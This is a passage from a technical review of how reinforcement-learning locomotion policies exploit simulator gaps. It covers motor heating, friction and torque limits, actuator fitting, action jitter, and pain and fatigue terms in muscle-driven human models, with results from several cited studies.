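Suppose one gait heats one motor to 80 °C and the other eleven to 50 °C, while another gait heats all twelve to 60 °C. The ordinary average is 0.31 for the uneven gait and 0.5 for the even one, so a penalty based on the average would be lower for the gait that brings a motor close to shutdown. With p = 20, the penalty is 0.88 for the uneven gait and 0.5 for the even one, so the even gait scores better.

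Using only the highest score would also favour the even gait, but it would not reward the policy for cooling the second-hottest motor. With p = 20, cooling a motor from 76 °C counts about 14 per cent as much as cooling one from 80 °C by the same small amount. Cooling a motor at 60 °C has a negligible effect. Penalising differences between motors would also be flawed, because a policy could reduce the penalty by heating the cool ones.

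The team turned on the thermal penalty after 5,000 of up to 15,000 training iterations, when the policy could already cross the training terrain. This delay let the policy learn to walk before it had to limit heat, much as the gradual penalty did for the G1's shoulder.

Because the policy doesn't sense temperature, it walks the same way whether the motors are hot or cold, so it has to limit heating all the time. The residual policy of Wan and colleagues can use the robot's full ability while the motors are cool. How much this difference matters depends on how much performance the robot loses by using the lower-heat gait.

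### What the predicted temperatures achieved

Ségas and colleagues compared their method with a baseline policy and with the same baseline plus a penalty on squared torque. They used the highest penalty at which policies still learned to walk on all the training terrains. The table gives the predicted temperature of the hottest motor in simulation, with the robot carrying a 5 kg load at 1 metre per second.

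| Policy | Hottest steady temperature (°C) | Speed error on stairs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 131 | Reference |
| Baseline with squared-torque penalty | 80 | Similar increase to thermal weight 0.2, but less consistent |
| Thermal reward, weight 0.2 | 72 | 18–19% higher |
| Thermal reward, weight 0.3 | 67 | Higher, as on rough ground and downhill slopes |

The thermal policy with weight 0.2 ran 59 °C cooler than the baseline, and the squared-torque penalty alone achieved 51 °C of that reduction. A team without a thermal model could therefore get most of the improvement from a term that any simulator can compute. The thermal network is still useful, because the 80 °C reached with the squared-torque penalty is close to the 86 °C shutdown temperature. At a weight of 0.1, however, the thermal reward did no better than the squared-torque penalty.

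The extra error on stairs is small, at 0.02 or 0.03 metres per second for a commanded speed of 0.8 metres per second. On uphill slopes, the thermal policy's final position error was 20 per cent lower than the baseline's. All the policies stayed upright in at least 99.7 per cent of trials on the hardest terrains.

The team then ran the baseline and the thermal policy with weight 0.2 on a real Go2 carrying 5 kg. The baseline overheated after 19 minutes and 1.1 km. The thermal policy walked for 174 minutes and 10.0 km, until the battery ran out, and its hottest motor was still 14 degrees below the shutdown temperature. The room was 4 degrees cooler during the baseline run, which should have helped the baseline.

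The robot drew 142 watts with the thermal policy and 244 with the baseline. The thermal policy ran for 174 minutes, using about 412 watt-hours from the battery. The same energy would have run the baseline for about 101 minutes if its motors had not overheated. Avoiding the overheating shutdown therefore accounts for the gain from 19 to about 101 minutes, and lower power consumption accounts for the rest.

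With no load on a factory circuit with stairs and a ramp, the baseline overheated after 25 laps, in 111 minutes. The thermal policy completed 47 laps in 193 minutes on one battery, with a peak temperature of 64 °C. The smaller gap is consistent with the robot carrying no load, since a lighter robot needs less torque and heat rises with the square of torque.

These hardware results come from one run per policy in each setting, although differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. A more serious limitation is that the team didn't run the squared-torque baseline on the robot. In simulation, that policy's hottest motor settled at 80 °C in 30 °C air, so it might also have avoided shutdown in a cool room. With a 5 kg load, the real robot ran hotter than the simulation predicted, by 4.6 °C for the thermal policy. A similar error would bring the squared-torque policy to about 85 °C in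 30 °C air, which is almost exactly the shutdown temperature.

### A crouch that earned almost nothing

On the robot, the baseline policy walked in a crouch, while the thermal policy kept the body high and level. The A1 had also carried its body higher under its thermal reward. A crouch puts the knees further from the line of the ground force, so the motors need more torque just to hold the robot up.

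Both policies followed the same 1 metre per second command on flat ground, but the crouching baseline used 72 per cent more power. The crouch did not make the robot faster, so most of the extra heat was a side effect of the posture. The baseline's simulation did not discourage crouching, because its motors could hold the posture under load indefinitely.

The baseline's reward penalized joint power and uneven power across the joints, but these penalties tracked motor heat poorly. Mechanical power is torque multiplied by speed. A knee that stays bent under the robot's weight has high torque and almost no speed, so the power penalty is small even though the motor gets hot.

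The baseline's reward also had a term for body height, which Ségas and colleagues removed along with both power penalties when they added the thermal reward. If the target height was lower than the thermal policy's walking height, the height term would have rewarded some of the crouch. An experiment that changed only the thermal reward would show how much of the improvement came from each change.

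On stairs, a small part of the motor heat came from torque that helped the robot follow its commanded speed accurately and so increased its reward. At a weight of 0.1, the thermal reward reduced unnecessary heat with no clear loss of accuracy on any terrain. Larger weights also removed torque that the robot was using, so accuracy fell on stairs at 0.2 and on other terrains too at 0.3, for only 2 to 4 degrees of extra thermal margin. The tyrannosaur's bone stress showed a similar pattern.

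Racing leaves much less unnecessary motor heat to eliminate. Inami and colleagues fitted their G1 humanoid with heat-dissipation plates and a program that slows it when the motor electronics pass 120 °C. In the 100 metres, they capped the commanded speed at 5.6 metres per second. The electronics warmed from 52 to 120 °C in 22 seconds, and the program began to slow the robot shortly before it finished, at 24.3 seconds. In the 1,500 metres, they capped the commanded speed at 4.0 metres per second, and the temperature peaked at 119 °C near the end of the race, which lasted almost eight minutes.

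At the sprint setting, the robot would have had to slow down long before the end of the longer race. Running faster produced more heat, so a simulator that doesn't model heat would greatly overestimate how fast the robot could run 1,500 metres. The team set a different speed limit for each distance by hand because the running policies had no information about temperature.

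## Friction, torque limits and rapid jitter

A robot needs enough grip and motor power to make a movement at all, and heat limits how long it can keep the movement up. Simulators include friction and usually cap torque, but a wrong value or an oversimplified formula can still allow movements that no real robot could perform. A real robot that attempts them usually slips, falls or overloads a motor.

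### Grip and the tightest turn

A foot stays in place only while the sideways force on it is small enough:

F ≤ μ N

Here F is the sideways force, N is the normal force that presses the foot against the ground, and μ is the friction coefficient. A foot pressed down with 100 newtons can resist 100 newtons of sideways force if μ is 1.0, but only 50 if μ is 0.5.

On level ground, the normal forces on all the feet add up, on average, to the robot's weight, mg. Following a circle of radius r at speed v takes a sideways force of m v²/r. The mass cancels, and the tightest possible turn is

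r = v² / (μ g)

At 3 metres per second, this minimum turning radius is 0.92 metres with a friction coefficient of 1.0 and 1.83 metres with 0.5. If a simulated floor has a coefficient of 1.0 and the reward is higher for faster laps, training will tighten the turns towards 0.92 metres, because a shorter path takes less time. On a real floor with a coefficient of 0.5, that turn needs twice the available force, so the feet slide outwards. The shortest stopping distance from the same speed also doubles, from 0.46 to 0.92 metres.

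In *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained BlackPanther2, a 36.5 kg four-legged robot that reached 13.2 metres per second on a treadmill. They found that stable running obeys vω ≈ μg, another form of the same limit, where v is speed, ω is the turning rate in radians per second, μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. At 12 metres per second with a friction coefficient of 1.0, the robot can turn at no more than 0.82 radians per second, on a circle almost 15 metres in radius.

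Many reward functions penalise the horizontal speed of a foot while it touches the ground. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this penalty a weight of 0.1. The penalty can't correct for a simulated floor with too much grip, because a foot that would slip on a real floor doesn't slip in the simulator. Varying the friction coefficient during training at least exposes the policy to slippery floors.

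### False forces from soft contact

Even with the right friction coefficient, the contact calculation can produce forces that don't exist in reality. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026) describes practical contact models as "phenomenological", meaning they reproduce how contacts behave but not the microscopic mechanism behind that behavior.

Some simulators simplify the friction law to make contact forces easier to compute. In one common version, a sliding object rises until it hovers at a height of μ v h, where μ is the friction coefficient, v is the sliding speed and h is the length of a time step. With a coefficient of 0.5 and 5-millisecond steps, an object sliding at 1 metre per second would hover 2.5 millimetres above the floor. *Complementarity-Free Multi-Contact Modeling and Optimization for Dexterous Manipulation* (2024) demonstrates the effect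 with a sphere that should keep accelerating. The false lift pushes the sphere against a surface above it, and its speed levels off.

MuJoCo's softened contacts can also let objects glide without touching each other or creep as if through a thick fluid, according to *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021). Some softening is deliberate. *A Comparative Analysis of Contact Models in Trajectory Optimization for Manipulation* (2018) explains that letting small forces act before two bodies touch helps an optimiser discover useful contacts but makes the simulation less accurate. These early forces can let a simulated foot push off the floor slightly before reaching it.

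Soft contact is also very sensitive to position. *Contact-UAN* (Fey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that raising a simulated G1 humanoid by 2 millimetres cut the normal force by roughly half. The available friction would also halve until the robot settled back into the floor.

*Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) compares the main methods for simulating contact and concludes that some common approximations can severely widen the gap between simulation and reality. These comparisons test only the contact calculations, so it remains unclear how often training exploits such errors.

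### Why motors lose torque at speed

A spinning motor also works as a generator, producing a voltage called back-EMF that opposes the supply voltage and grows with speed. The faster the motor turns, the less voltage remains to drive the current that produces torque. A fixed torque cap doesn't account for this loss, so a simulated leg can swing fast and push hard at the same time.

*Booster Lab* (2026) describes a simple correction for the Booster T1 humanoid. The team measured each motor's torque at different speeds and found the point where torque starts to fall. They set the simulator's torque and speed limits at that point, which for the knee is 60 newton metres and 12.57 radians per second. This keeps the policy within what the motor can do, but also rules out higher speeds that the real motor can reach at low torque.

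A racing robot needs those speeds. In *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Shin, Song and colleagues (2023) included the full torque-speed limit in training. Their 45 kg robot Hound ran at 6.5 metres per second, then a record for four-legged robots with electric motors.

Tao and colleagues added an effect that simpler formulas leave out. A motor turning under load also needs a second voltage, at right angles to the one that produces torque, and the two share the same supply:

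v_d² + v_q² ≤ V²

Here v_q is the torque-producing voltage, v_d is the second voltage, and V is the maximum supply voltage, about 32.9 volts in BlackPanther2. If back-EMF takes up 25 volts, the simpler formula leaves 7.9 volts to drive current. But when v_d is 11.6 volts, v_q can't exceed 30.8 volts, so only 5.8 volts remain and the motor produces about 27 per cent less torque. Tao and colleagues also reduced the simulated torque at high currents, where the motor's magnetic material saturates and each extra amp adds less torque.

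On BlackPanther2, the policy trained with the full motor model reached a top speed of 12.4 metres per second, compared with 11.7 for the simpler voltage formula and 11.0 with no torque-speed limit. The stricter simulator produced a faster policy because a gait that depends on impossible torque fails immediately on a real robot.

### Fitting the simulator to a real robot

Even when a motor is below its torque limit, friction in the gears, the inertia of the rotor and delays in the electronics affect how the joint responds. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, measure these effects with a method called PACE. They suspend the robot so that its legs swing freely, move all the joints back and forth at a gradually rising frequency for 20 to 60 seconds, and record the joint angles. They then send the same commands to 4,096 simulated copies with different settings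 and use an evolutionary algorithm to search for the settings that best reproduce the recording.

PACE fits four numbers for each joint:

- inertia
- damping, a resistance that grows with speed
- friction, a resistance that doesn't depend on speed
- a constant offset in the measured angle

It also fits one delay for the whole robot, so a robot with twelve joints has 49 parameters to fit. The search takes 10 to 24 hours on one graphics processor and needs no torque sensors.

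For ANYmal, a 52.8 kg four-legged robot, the fitted damping was about 5 newton metres for each radian per second. A joint turning at 4 radians per second therefore loses about 20 newton metres, more than a fifth of its maximum torque of 89. In a simulator without damping, the joint doesn't lose that torque. When Bjelonic and colleagues trained a policy without any actuator model, the real ANYmal failed to walk forwards and a crane had to catch it. With a policy trained using PACE, it walked at about 0.85 metres per second when commanded to walk at 1.

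The errors can be even larger for small, cheap motors. *Around the World* (2026) describes a 270-gram robot whose simulated joint angles were wrong by about 0.49 radians (28 degrees) with the manufacturer's settings. Fitting the stiffness, damping, inertia and friction reduced the error to less than 0.03 radians.

A fitted model can reproduce a robot's motion even when its physical parameters are wrong. On another robot, Tytan, the fitted inertia of one hip joint was about four times what Bjelonic and colleagues expected from the motor. Part of the excess came from the thigh, whose measured inertia was more than three times the value in the design files. Counting the thigh's inertia as the rotor's makes little difference to walking, but it would give the wrong gear load in a hard landing. The fitted values also shift as the motors warm up and age.

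PACE did not model the battery's current limit. In simulation ANYmal ran at about 4 metres per second, but the real robot peaked near 3 because its battery supplies at most 32 amps. At 48 volts, that is about 1.5 kilowatts for the whole robot. If all twelve motors drew 150 watts at once, each might be within its own limit, but together they would need 1.8 kilowatts. A simulator that limits each motor separately can't represent this shared limit, and recordings of freely swinging legs are unlikely to reveal it. Bjelonic and colleagues plan to add limits on voltage and current.

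### Backlash and learned corrections

Gear teeth need a little space between them to turn freely. When a motor reverses, it crosses this gap before it moves the joint, an effect called backlash. *Sim-to-Real Transfer with Neural-Augmented Robot Simulation* (Golemo, Taïga and colleagues, 2018) tested how much backlash matters, using pairs of simulators that were identical except that one had backlash. Policies trained without backlash performed badly in the simulator that had it, although policies trained with backlash could do the tasks.

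Golemo and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict the difference between the two simulators, and used it to correct the one without backlash. On a task where an arm pushes a cylinder, policies trained in the corrected simulator did as well as those trained in the simulator with backlash. The method worked less well for striking a ball, because the recordings contained too few hits. The team also trained a correction on about half an hour of motion recorded from a small real arm. Policies trained with this correction did better than those trained in the original simulator.

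Delays can be just as important. In *Unlocking the Potential of Simulators*, Antonova and Cruciani (2017) trained a Baxter robot to swing a tool to a chosen angle in its grip. Policies trained in a detailed simulator with near-perfect control failed completely and sometimes dropped the tool. A policy trained in a much simpler simulator with delayed and noisy control succeeded about 93 per cent of the time with one tool and 83 per cent with another.

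In *Learning an Accurate Physics Simulator via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Google researchers Jiang and Tan (2021) describe a network that adjusts friction and motor strength during the simulation based on the robot's state, for instance to weaken a motor at high speed. A second network learns to distinguish simulated motion from recorded motion, and the first learns to make them indistinguishable. With less than ten minutes of data, the method improved walking on a soft floor, but this test used another simulator in place of a real robot.

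Actuator networks learn only the motor's behaviour and leave the rest of the physics unchanged. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) traces the idea to Hwangbo and colleagues, who trained a network to predict the torque at each joint of a four-legged robot. Their method needs torque sensors, which many robots lack. Bjelonic and colleagues found that a recent actuator network and PACE gave similar walking speeds on ANYmal, although PACE needed only about 20 seconds of data.

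Fey and colleagues avoid torque sensors by comparing joint motion. They recorded 6.5 minutes of a real G1 walking and trained a network to adjust the simulated joint commands until the simulated joints moved like the real ones. At commanded speeds of 1 to 2.5 metres per second, new policies trained in the corrected simulator ran as fast as policies from the ordinary simulator but used 20 per cent less torque. If the reduction were even across the motors and over time, the motor windings would produce 36 per cent less heat. At 3 metres per second, the policy from the ordinary simulator triggered the robot's overheating protection within a few seconds, while the policy from the corrected simulator kept running.

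Fey and colleagues also trained policies to jump higher. The policy from the ordinary simulator failed on landing, which they consider consistent with exploiting errors in the motor model. However, the policies from the ordinary simulator also trained with randomly varied robot settings, while the new ones did not. Such variation can make a policy overcautious, so some of the torque saving may have come from removing it.

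### Why policies switch between extremes

The bang-bang control that Seyde and colleagues studied, which uses only full power forwards or backwards, leads to jitter. The policy must switch between the two very quickly to hold a joint still. The simulated body responds mainly to the average torque, so the joint barely moves and the reward hardly changes.

A penalty proportional to the size of the action may not produce moderate actions. Seyde and colleagues show that the best policy under such a penalty switches between full power and no power. A squared penalty does make moderate actions worthwhile.

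Policies can learn jitter even when it lowers their score. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) trained policies on a very simple task in which the action is added to a position and the policy has to reach a target. If the target is 0.3 away, the right action is 0.3. An all-or-nothing policy would output 1 and overshoot by 0.7, then output −1 and end up 0.3 short again. The trained policies behaved much like this. The researchers suspect that policies learn to oscillate early in training and then can't unlearn it. They also found that jitter is more likely when a policy sends commands much faster than the machine can respond.

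### How switching heats motors and wears gears

Motor heat depends on the square of torque, so forward and backward torques both add heat even when their effects on motion cancel. A joint that needs an average torque of 5 newton metres can hold 5 steadily, or apply +20 for five-eighths of the time and −20 for the rest. The alternating torque produces 16 times as much heat in the winding.

Each torque reversal can damage gears by driving their teeth across the backlash gap and into the opposite faces. If a policy sends 50 commands per second and reverses the torque each time, the gears go through 25 load cycles per second, or 90,000 per hour. A gear that could survive a million such cycles would last about 11 hours. When collecting data, Bjelonic and colleagues tested sudden random joint movements on their 4.2 kg robot but avoided them on the larger ones to spare the transmissions.

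### Penalties for jitter

The table gives three common penalties for jitter, where a_t is the action at step t and α is a joint's acceleration. Each penalty is a sum over the joints. The weights come from the walking policies of Qian and colleagues.

| Penalty | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Action rate | (a_t − a_{t−1})² | 0.01 |
| Second difference | (a_t − 2a_{t−1} + a_{t−2})² | 0.01 |
| Joint acceleration | α² | 0.00000025 |

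An action that rises by 0.1 at every step has an action-rate penalty of 0.01 and a second-difference penalty of zero, before weighting. An action that alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 has penalties of 0.04 and 0.16. The second-difference penalty therefore discourages reversals without penalizing fast, steady movement. The acceleration weight is tiny because acceleration values are large. A joint acceleration of 100 radians per second squared reduces the reward by only 0.0025 units per step.

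*Towards Quadrupedal Jumping and Walking for Dynamic Locomotion using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a penalty based on the number of motors whose torque has changed direction since the previous step. This penalty relates more directly to backlash.

Mysore and colleagues put the penalty in the training algorithm instead of the reward. Their method, CAPS, has two terms:

L_T = ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖

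L_S = ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄_t)‖

Here π(s) is the policy's action in state s, and s̄_t is a slightly altered copy of the state s_t. The first term discourages changes in action between successive steps, and the second discourages different actions in nearly identical states, so that sensor noise doesn't shake the motors. CAPS leaves the reward unchanged, so scores with and without it are comparable. On the simulated Ant, CAPS raised the average score for all four learning algorithms, although individual results varied widely, so jitter was probably a side effect. On a pendulum task, it lowered three of the four averages, so fast switching may have earned some reward.

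### Measured effects on power, heat and wear

Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS on a real quadcopter. They compared it with a conventional controller and with Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller whose rapid switching could overheat the motors. The CAPS rows are averages over ten trained policies.

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 5.0 | 8.1 |
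| Neuroflight | 5.2 | 22.9 |
| CAPS, first term only | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| CAPS, second term only | 14.9 | 4.6 |
| CAPS, both terms | 9.3 | 4.9 |

CAPS used 79 per cent less current than Neuroflight but had nearly twice the tracking error. The conventional controller was as accurate as Neuroflight with about a third of the current, so most of Neuroflight's extra current did not improve tracking. Mysore and colleagues also report less heating and wear with CAPS, but they publish no measurements of either. The reward functions also differed, so CAPS may not account for the whole reduction in current.

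*Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a smoothness penalty led to 60 per cent fewer equipment switches in a test of building heating and cooling. Frequent switching wastes energy in such systems. The number of switches is a closer measure of wear, but it doesn't show how much longer the equipment would last.

Smoothing a policy with a penalty that limits how sharply actions can change in every situation may prevent a robot from reacting quickly when it slips. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) makes this criticism of early methods such as CAPS, and describes later ones that allow sharper changes in some states than in others. Filtering the commands of a finished policy is simpler, but Mysore and colleagues found that some filters made their test policy lose control because it had been trained without them. *Learning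 Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) adds that filters slow a robot's response to disturbances, and that action-rate penalties need manual tuning for each task.

A smooth policy can still overheat a motor. Qian and colleagues trained their baseline policy with all three penalties in the table, and it overheated a knee motor.

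## Fatigue, pain and injury in simulated human bodies

Muscles tire with use, much as motors heat up, and a person who lands badly usually feels pain before anything breaks. Most simulated human bodies include neither fatigue nor pain. Researchers use these bodies to study walking, plan treatments and animate characters. An exploit produces a movement that no real person would make, which leads anyone relying on the simulation to the wrong conclusion about people but damages no hardware.

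### How a muscle-driven body works

In a muscle-driven model, the policy doesn't set joint torques directly. It sends each muscle an excitation between 0 and 1, which represents the nerve signal, and the muscle's activation a follows after a short delay. Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Run challenge*, give the muscle force in OpenSim, a biomechanics simulator, as

F = F_max (a f_active(l) f_velocity(v) + f_passive(l))

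Here F_max is the largest force the muscle can exert at a constant length, l is its length and v is the speed at which the length changes. The term f_passive is the resistance of a stretched muscle, which needs no activation. The formula has no term for how long the muscle has been working.

Ligaments stop a real joint from bending too far. The OpenSim model represents them at the hip, knee and ankle as springs that engage only near the ends of the joint's range and stiffen as the joint moves further. Straining a real ligament hurts and can tear it, but the simulated spring can exert any force for any length of time.

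Suppose that the ground pushes up on one foot with 700 newtons and the knee is bent, so that the force passes 5 cm behind the knee. The muscles must supply 35 newton metres to stop the leg from folding. If the knee bends slightly backwards instead, so that the force passes 5 cm in front of it, the ligament spring supplies the 35 newton metres and the muscles can relax. An effort penalty often happens to protect a robot's motors, but in a muscle-driven body it can encourage harmful postures, because it penalizes leaning on the joint stops less than using the muscles. It also doesn't penalize the impact of a hard landing.

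### The Learning to Run challenge

In 2017, 442 teams entered a competition to make a muscle-driven model run as far as possible in 10 seconds. The model had 18 leg muscles and moved only in a vertical plane, over a course with soft balls fixed to the ground. The organisers wanted to discourage running styles that would injure a person's joints, so they subtracted a penalty for ligament forces:

score = X − λ ∫ √L dt

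X is the distance covered in metres, and L is the sum of the squared ligament forces at each moment. The weight λ determines how many metres a given force deducts from the score. The organisers made a mistake when they set up the system, so λ was 10⁻⁷, much lower than they had intended.

If a single ligament pulls with 10,000 newtons for the full 10 seconds, slightly more force than the strongest muscle in the model can exert, √L is 10,000 and its integral is 100,000. Multiplying by 10⁻⁷ gives a penalty of 0.01 metres, which a runner could cancel by making one stride a centimetre longer. The highest score in the competition was 45.97.

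Even with a larger λ, the penalty would have had the same weakness as the soccer robots' knee penalty, because a weaker, longer pull can be penalized at least as heavily as a brief, violent one.

Kidziński and colleagues later ran the submitted policies on flat ground and compared their joint angles with those of 20 people running at 4 metres per second. The simulated hips swung further forwards and backwards than human hips. The knees were too bent when the foot landed, and they bent most at about 80 per cent of the stride instead of 65 per cent.

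It is hard to say how much of this came from the tiny penalty. A wide hip swing could engage the ligament springs, but the organisers point out that the model has to lift its leg higher because it can't swing it outwards to clear the ground. The knees were bent on landing, not locked against their stops. The comparison covers joint angles but not ligament forces. Rerunning the best entries with the intended λ would be a more direct test.

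*Learning to Run challenge solutions* (Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues, 2018), which contains the entrants' own accounts, describes other odd gaits. Some policies trained by Mikhail Pavlov, Sergey Kolesnikov and Sergey Plis used the muscles of only one leg, while the other leg followed. A person's leg would soon tire, but the simulated leg could continue indefinitely. The team then added a mirror image of every training sample so that the policy learned to use both legs equally, which raised their best score from 30.9 to 38.5. Since one-legged running scored worse than running with both legs, it was not an exploit. Training had got stuck on that gait, and the model had no fatigue to discourage it.

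Another team's policy learned to step on large balls instead of avoiding them. A person who did this at full speed could twist an ankle, but the model's ankle only bends forwards and backwards.

### Adding a cost for pain

Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations*, trained muscle-driven models to walk at about 1.2 metres per second without copying recordings of people. Their reward has three parts:

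reward = speed − effort − pain

The speed term rises until the model reaches the target speed and then stays constant. The effort term penalises the cube of each muscle's activation, abrupt changes in excitation and the number of active muscles. These two terms weren't enough. The models could push their knees far past straight and let the joint limits hold up the leg, which kept muscle activity low. This is the exploit in the knee example above, and the pain term is there to remove it:

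pain = w₃ Σ τ_limit + w₄ Σ F_foot

The first sum in the pain term adds up the torques with which the joints press against their limits. The second adds up the vertical forces on the feet, but only when they exceed 1.2 times body weight. Ordinary walking stays close to these limits, so the pain term has little effect on a natural gait. In the journal version, *Emergence of natural and robust bipedal walking*, Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2025) explain that they use "pain" to mean mechanical loads that could lead to injury, not pain in the medical sense, and that the joint limits represent soft tissue.

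A strong effort penalty at the start of training stopped the models from learning to walk. The program therefore raises the penalty on muscle activation only while the model is walking well, and lowers it when performance drops.

The researchers trained the policies without human data but used it to choose the other weights. They averaged the simulated joint angles over many strides and measured how much of the stride fell within one standard deviation of the human average. They then searched for one set of weights that matched well across four models.

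| Model | Muscles | Match with human walking |
|---|---|---|
| H0918 (moves in a plane) | 18 | 67% |
| H1622 | 22 | 73% |
| H2190 | 90 | 50% |
| MyoLeg | 80 | 43% |

An older type of controller, based on human reflexes, scored 68 per cent on the simplest model. It was much less stable than the trained policy on uneven ground, covering an average of 2.5 metres compared with 10.4.

The percentages in the table are best cases, because Schumacher and colleagues chose the weights to raise the match and then reported the most human-like policy from ten training runs. The results show that a reward with a pain term can produce roughly human walking, but the researchers didn't test whether it would predict a gait that nobody had measured. The measure is strict, though, because a joint-angle curve with the right shape scores badly if it is slightly shifted. The researchers also removed parts of the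 reward, and only the full version gave human-like gaits with low muscle activity on all four models. They did not compare the simulated joint loads with loads that injure people.

The same group trained the models to run as fast as possible, without the effort term. The models often crossed their legs and knocked them together, hopping instead of running. The pain term covers joint limits and landings but not collisions between body parts, so the researchers had to add another penalty. With it, the models reached top speeds of 5.0 to 6.5 metres per second.

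The landing threshold of 1.2 times body weight is also too low for running. If each foot is on the ground for 30 per cent of the stride, the average force during contact must be 1/(2 × 0.3), or about 1.7 times body weight, to support the body. Even a very smooth run therefore exceeds the threshold.

### Turning pain into a chance of survival

A pain cost subtracts from the reward, so its effect depends on how large the other terms are. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the subtraction with a probability. The reward in their method is 1 minus muscle effort, and everything else becomes a limit:

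- a walking speed between 1.085 and 1.315 metres per second
- a force of at most 1.3 times body weight on either foot
- torques against the joint limits of at most 10 newton metres at the hip, 80 at the knee and 20 at the ankle, with a separate limit for the lower back
- no more than a third of the muscles active at once

At each step, the program adds up how far the body exceeds these limits and converts the total c into a probability of continuing:

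α = exp(−0.2 c)

The rule multiplies the reward for that step and all later steps by α. If the knee presses against its stop with 160 newton metres, twice the limit, c is 1 and α is 0.82. That step removes 18 per cent of the reward the policy could still have earned. After ten such steps, which take a quarter of a second, 14 per cent remains. The rule resembles the one for the one-legged robot that does flips, but here the probability depends on the size of the overload, and the simulated body keeps moving, so the program can still collect data from it.

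The table compares this method with the 2023 method. Each figure is an average over three training runs at the point where the match was highest.

| Model | Match, survival method | Training steps | Match, 2023 method | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H0918 | 75.9% | 4 million | 75.8% | 20 million |
| H1622 | 70.1% | 31 million | 69.3% | 41 million |
| H2190 | 62.9% | 21 million | 64.6% | 90 million |

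These percentages aren't comparable with those in the earlier table, because the new measure gives partial credit to curves just outside the human range and counts the force on the feet. The survival method produced equally human-like gaits, and training was much steadier because the weights didn't keep changing. The method also reached its best match sooner on all three models, although Milosevic and colleagues warn against treating this as a general measure of learning speed.

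An engineer can interpret a limit in newton metres more easily than an abstract weight. But the researchers chose the limits by searching for the values that gave the most human-like walking, much as the 2023 team had searched for weights, and didn't base them on measurements of injury. The limit for the lower back varied in a way that a measured tolerance of the human spine would not. It was 10 newton metres on one model and 80 on another. On a third it was normally 80, but 40 in the run with the best match.

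The force limit may also have distorted the gait. The new policies had more realistic foot forces but less realistic ankle movement, because they tended to land on their toes. Milosevic and colleagues suggest that this was the only way to stay below the limit. The models have no soft tissue in the feet to cushion a heel strike, so a limit that suits a real foot may be too strict for a simulated one.

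In a separate test, the researchers removed every limit except the minimum speed, and muscle effort went up. The other limits had therefore helped training find gaits that took less effort, as well as making them more natural.

### Three compartments for a tiring muscle

None of these costs makes a muscle weaker with use. The usual way to add fatigue is the three-compartment model, which the biomechanics researchers Ting Xia and Laura Frey Law published in 2008. It treats a muscle as a large number of small units, each of which is active, resting or fatigued. Cheema, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Fatigued Movements for Virtual Character Animation*, give the equations as

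dM_A/dt = C − F M_A

dM_R/dt = −C + R M_F

dM_F/dt = F M_A − R M_F

M_A, M_R and M_F are the active, resting and fatigued shares of the muscle, which add up to 100 per cent. Active units tire at the rate F, and fatigued units recover at the rate R. A later version of the model multiplies R by a factor during rest. The drive C activates resting units when the load needs more force, and returns active units to rest when it needs less. If no resting units are left, the muscle can't produce the required force. The muscle's remaining strength is 100 per cent minus M_F.

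If a muscle with F = 0.1 and R = 0.02 per second holds half of its maximum load, 5 per cent of its units tire every second at first. After about 11 seconds, half of the units are fatigued and the rest are all active, so the muscle can no longer hold the full load. If it continues at full effort, its force falls towards R/(F + R), or about 17 per cent of the maximum, where recovery balances fatigue. Cheema and colleagues put this level at 20 per cent, which they say agrees with experiments. When the muscle rests, the fatigued share halves every 35 seconds.

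This model takes little compute because it adds only three numbers per muscle and its only input is the load as a share of maximum strength. It can therefore also describe a joint driven by a motor instead of muscles.

### Weaker joints and the discovery of rest

Cheema and colleagues applied the model to a simulated human with torque-driven joints. They first trained policies to imitate short recordings of a backflip, a cartwheel, hopping, running and a spinning kick, and noted the highest torque at each joint. They then gave every joint direction its own fatigue model and lowered its torque cap as it tired:

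torque cap = (1 − M_F) × highest torque

A knee with a highest torque of 800 newton metres and a fatigued share of 60 per cent can therefore produce only 320.

When the researchers applied the declining caps to an already trained policy, the character fell over. They had to continue training with the caps in place and give the policy each joint's fatigue level as an input. Every episode started at a random level of fatigue, for the same reason that the thermal policies started with motors at random temperatures.

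The policies then learned to rest, although the reward had no term for resting. After three cartwheels, the character stood or walked for roughly 13 seconds until it was strong enough for another. A cartwheel attempted with weak arms is likely to fail, so the policy can get more reward by waiting. As it tired, the character also kicked and jumped lower and tucked more tightly in backflips.

The team also tested a fatigue reward without torque caps, based on Cheema's earlier work on pointing movements. The results were almost the reverse of human fatigue. The character kicked low while fresh and higher as its calculated strength declined. It even jumped higher than in the recording, apparently because its muscles could "rest" while falling. It could exploit the fatigue reward this way because its joints still had their full strength, whereas a tired character with a torque cap can't make that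 jump.

In a further test, the researchers gave the simulated Ant joints that tire. The ordinary Ant moved fast and jumped on its hind legs, while the one with tiring joints stayed low and walked slowly on all fours. The jumping gait therefore depended on joints that never tired. Whether that gait counts as an exploit depends on how fast an Ant should tire, which can't be determined from any real animal.

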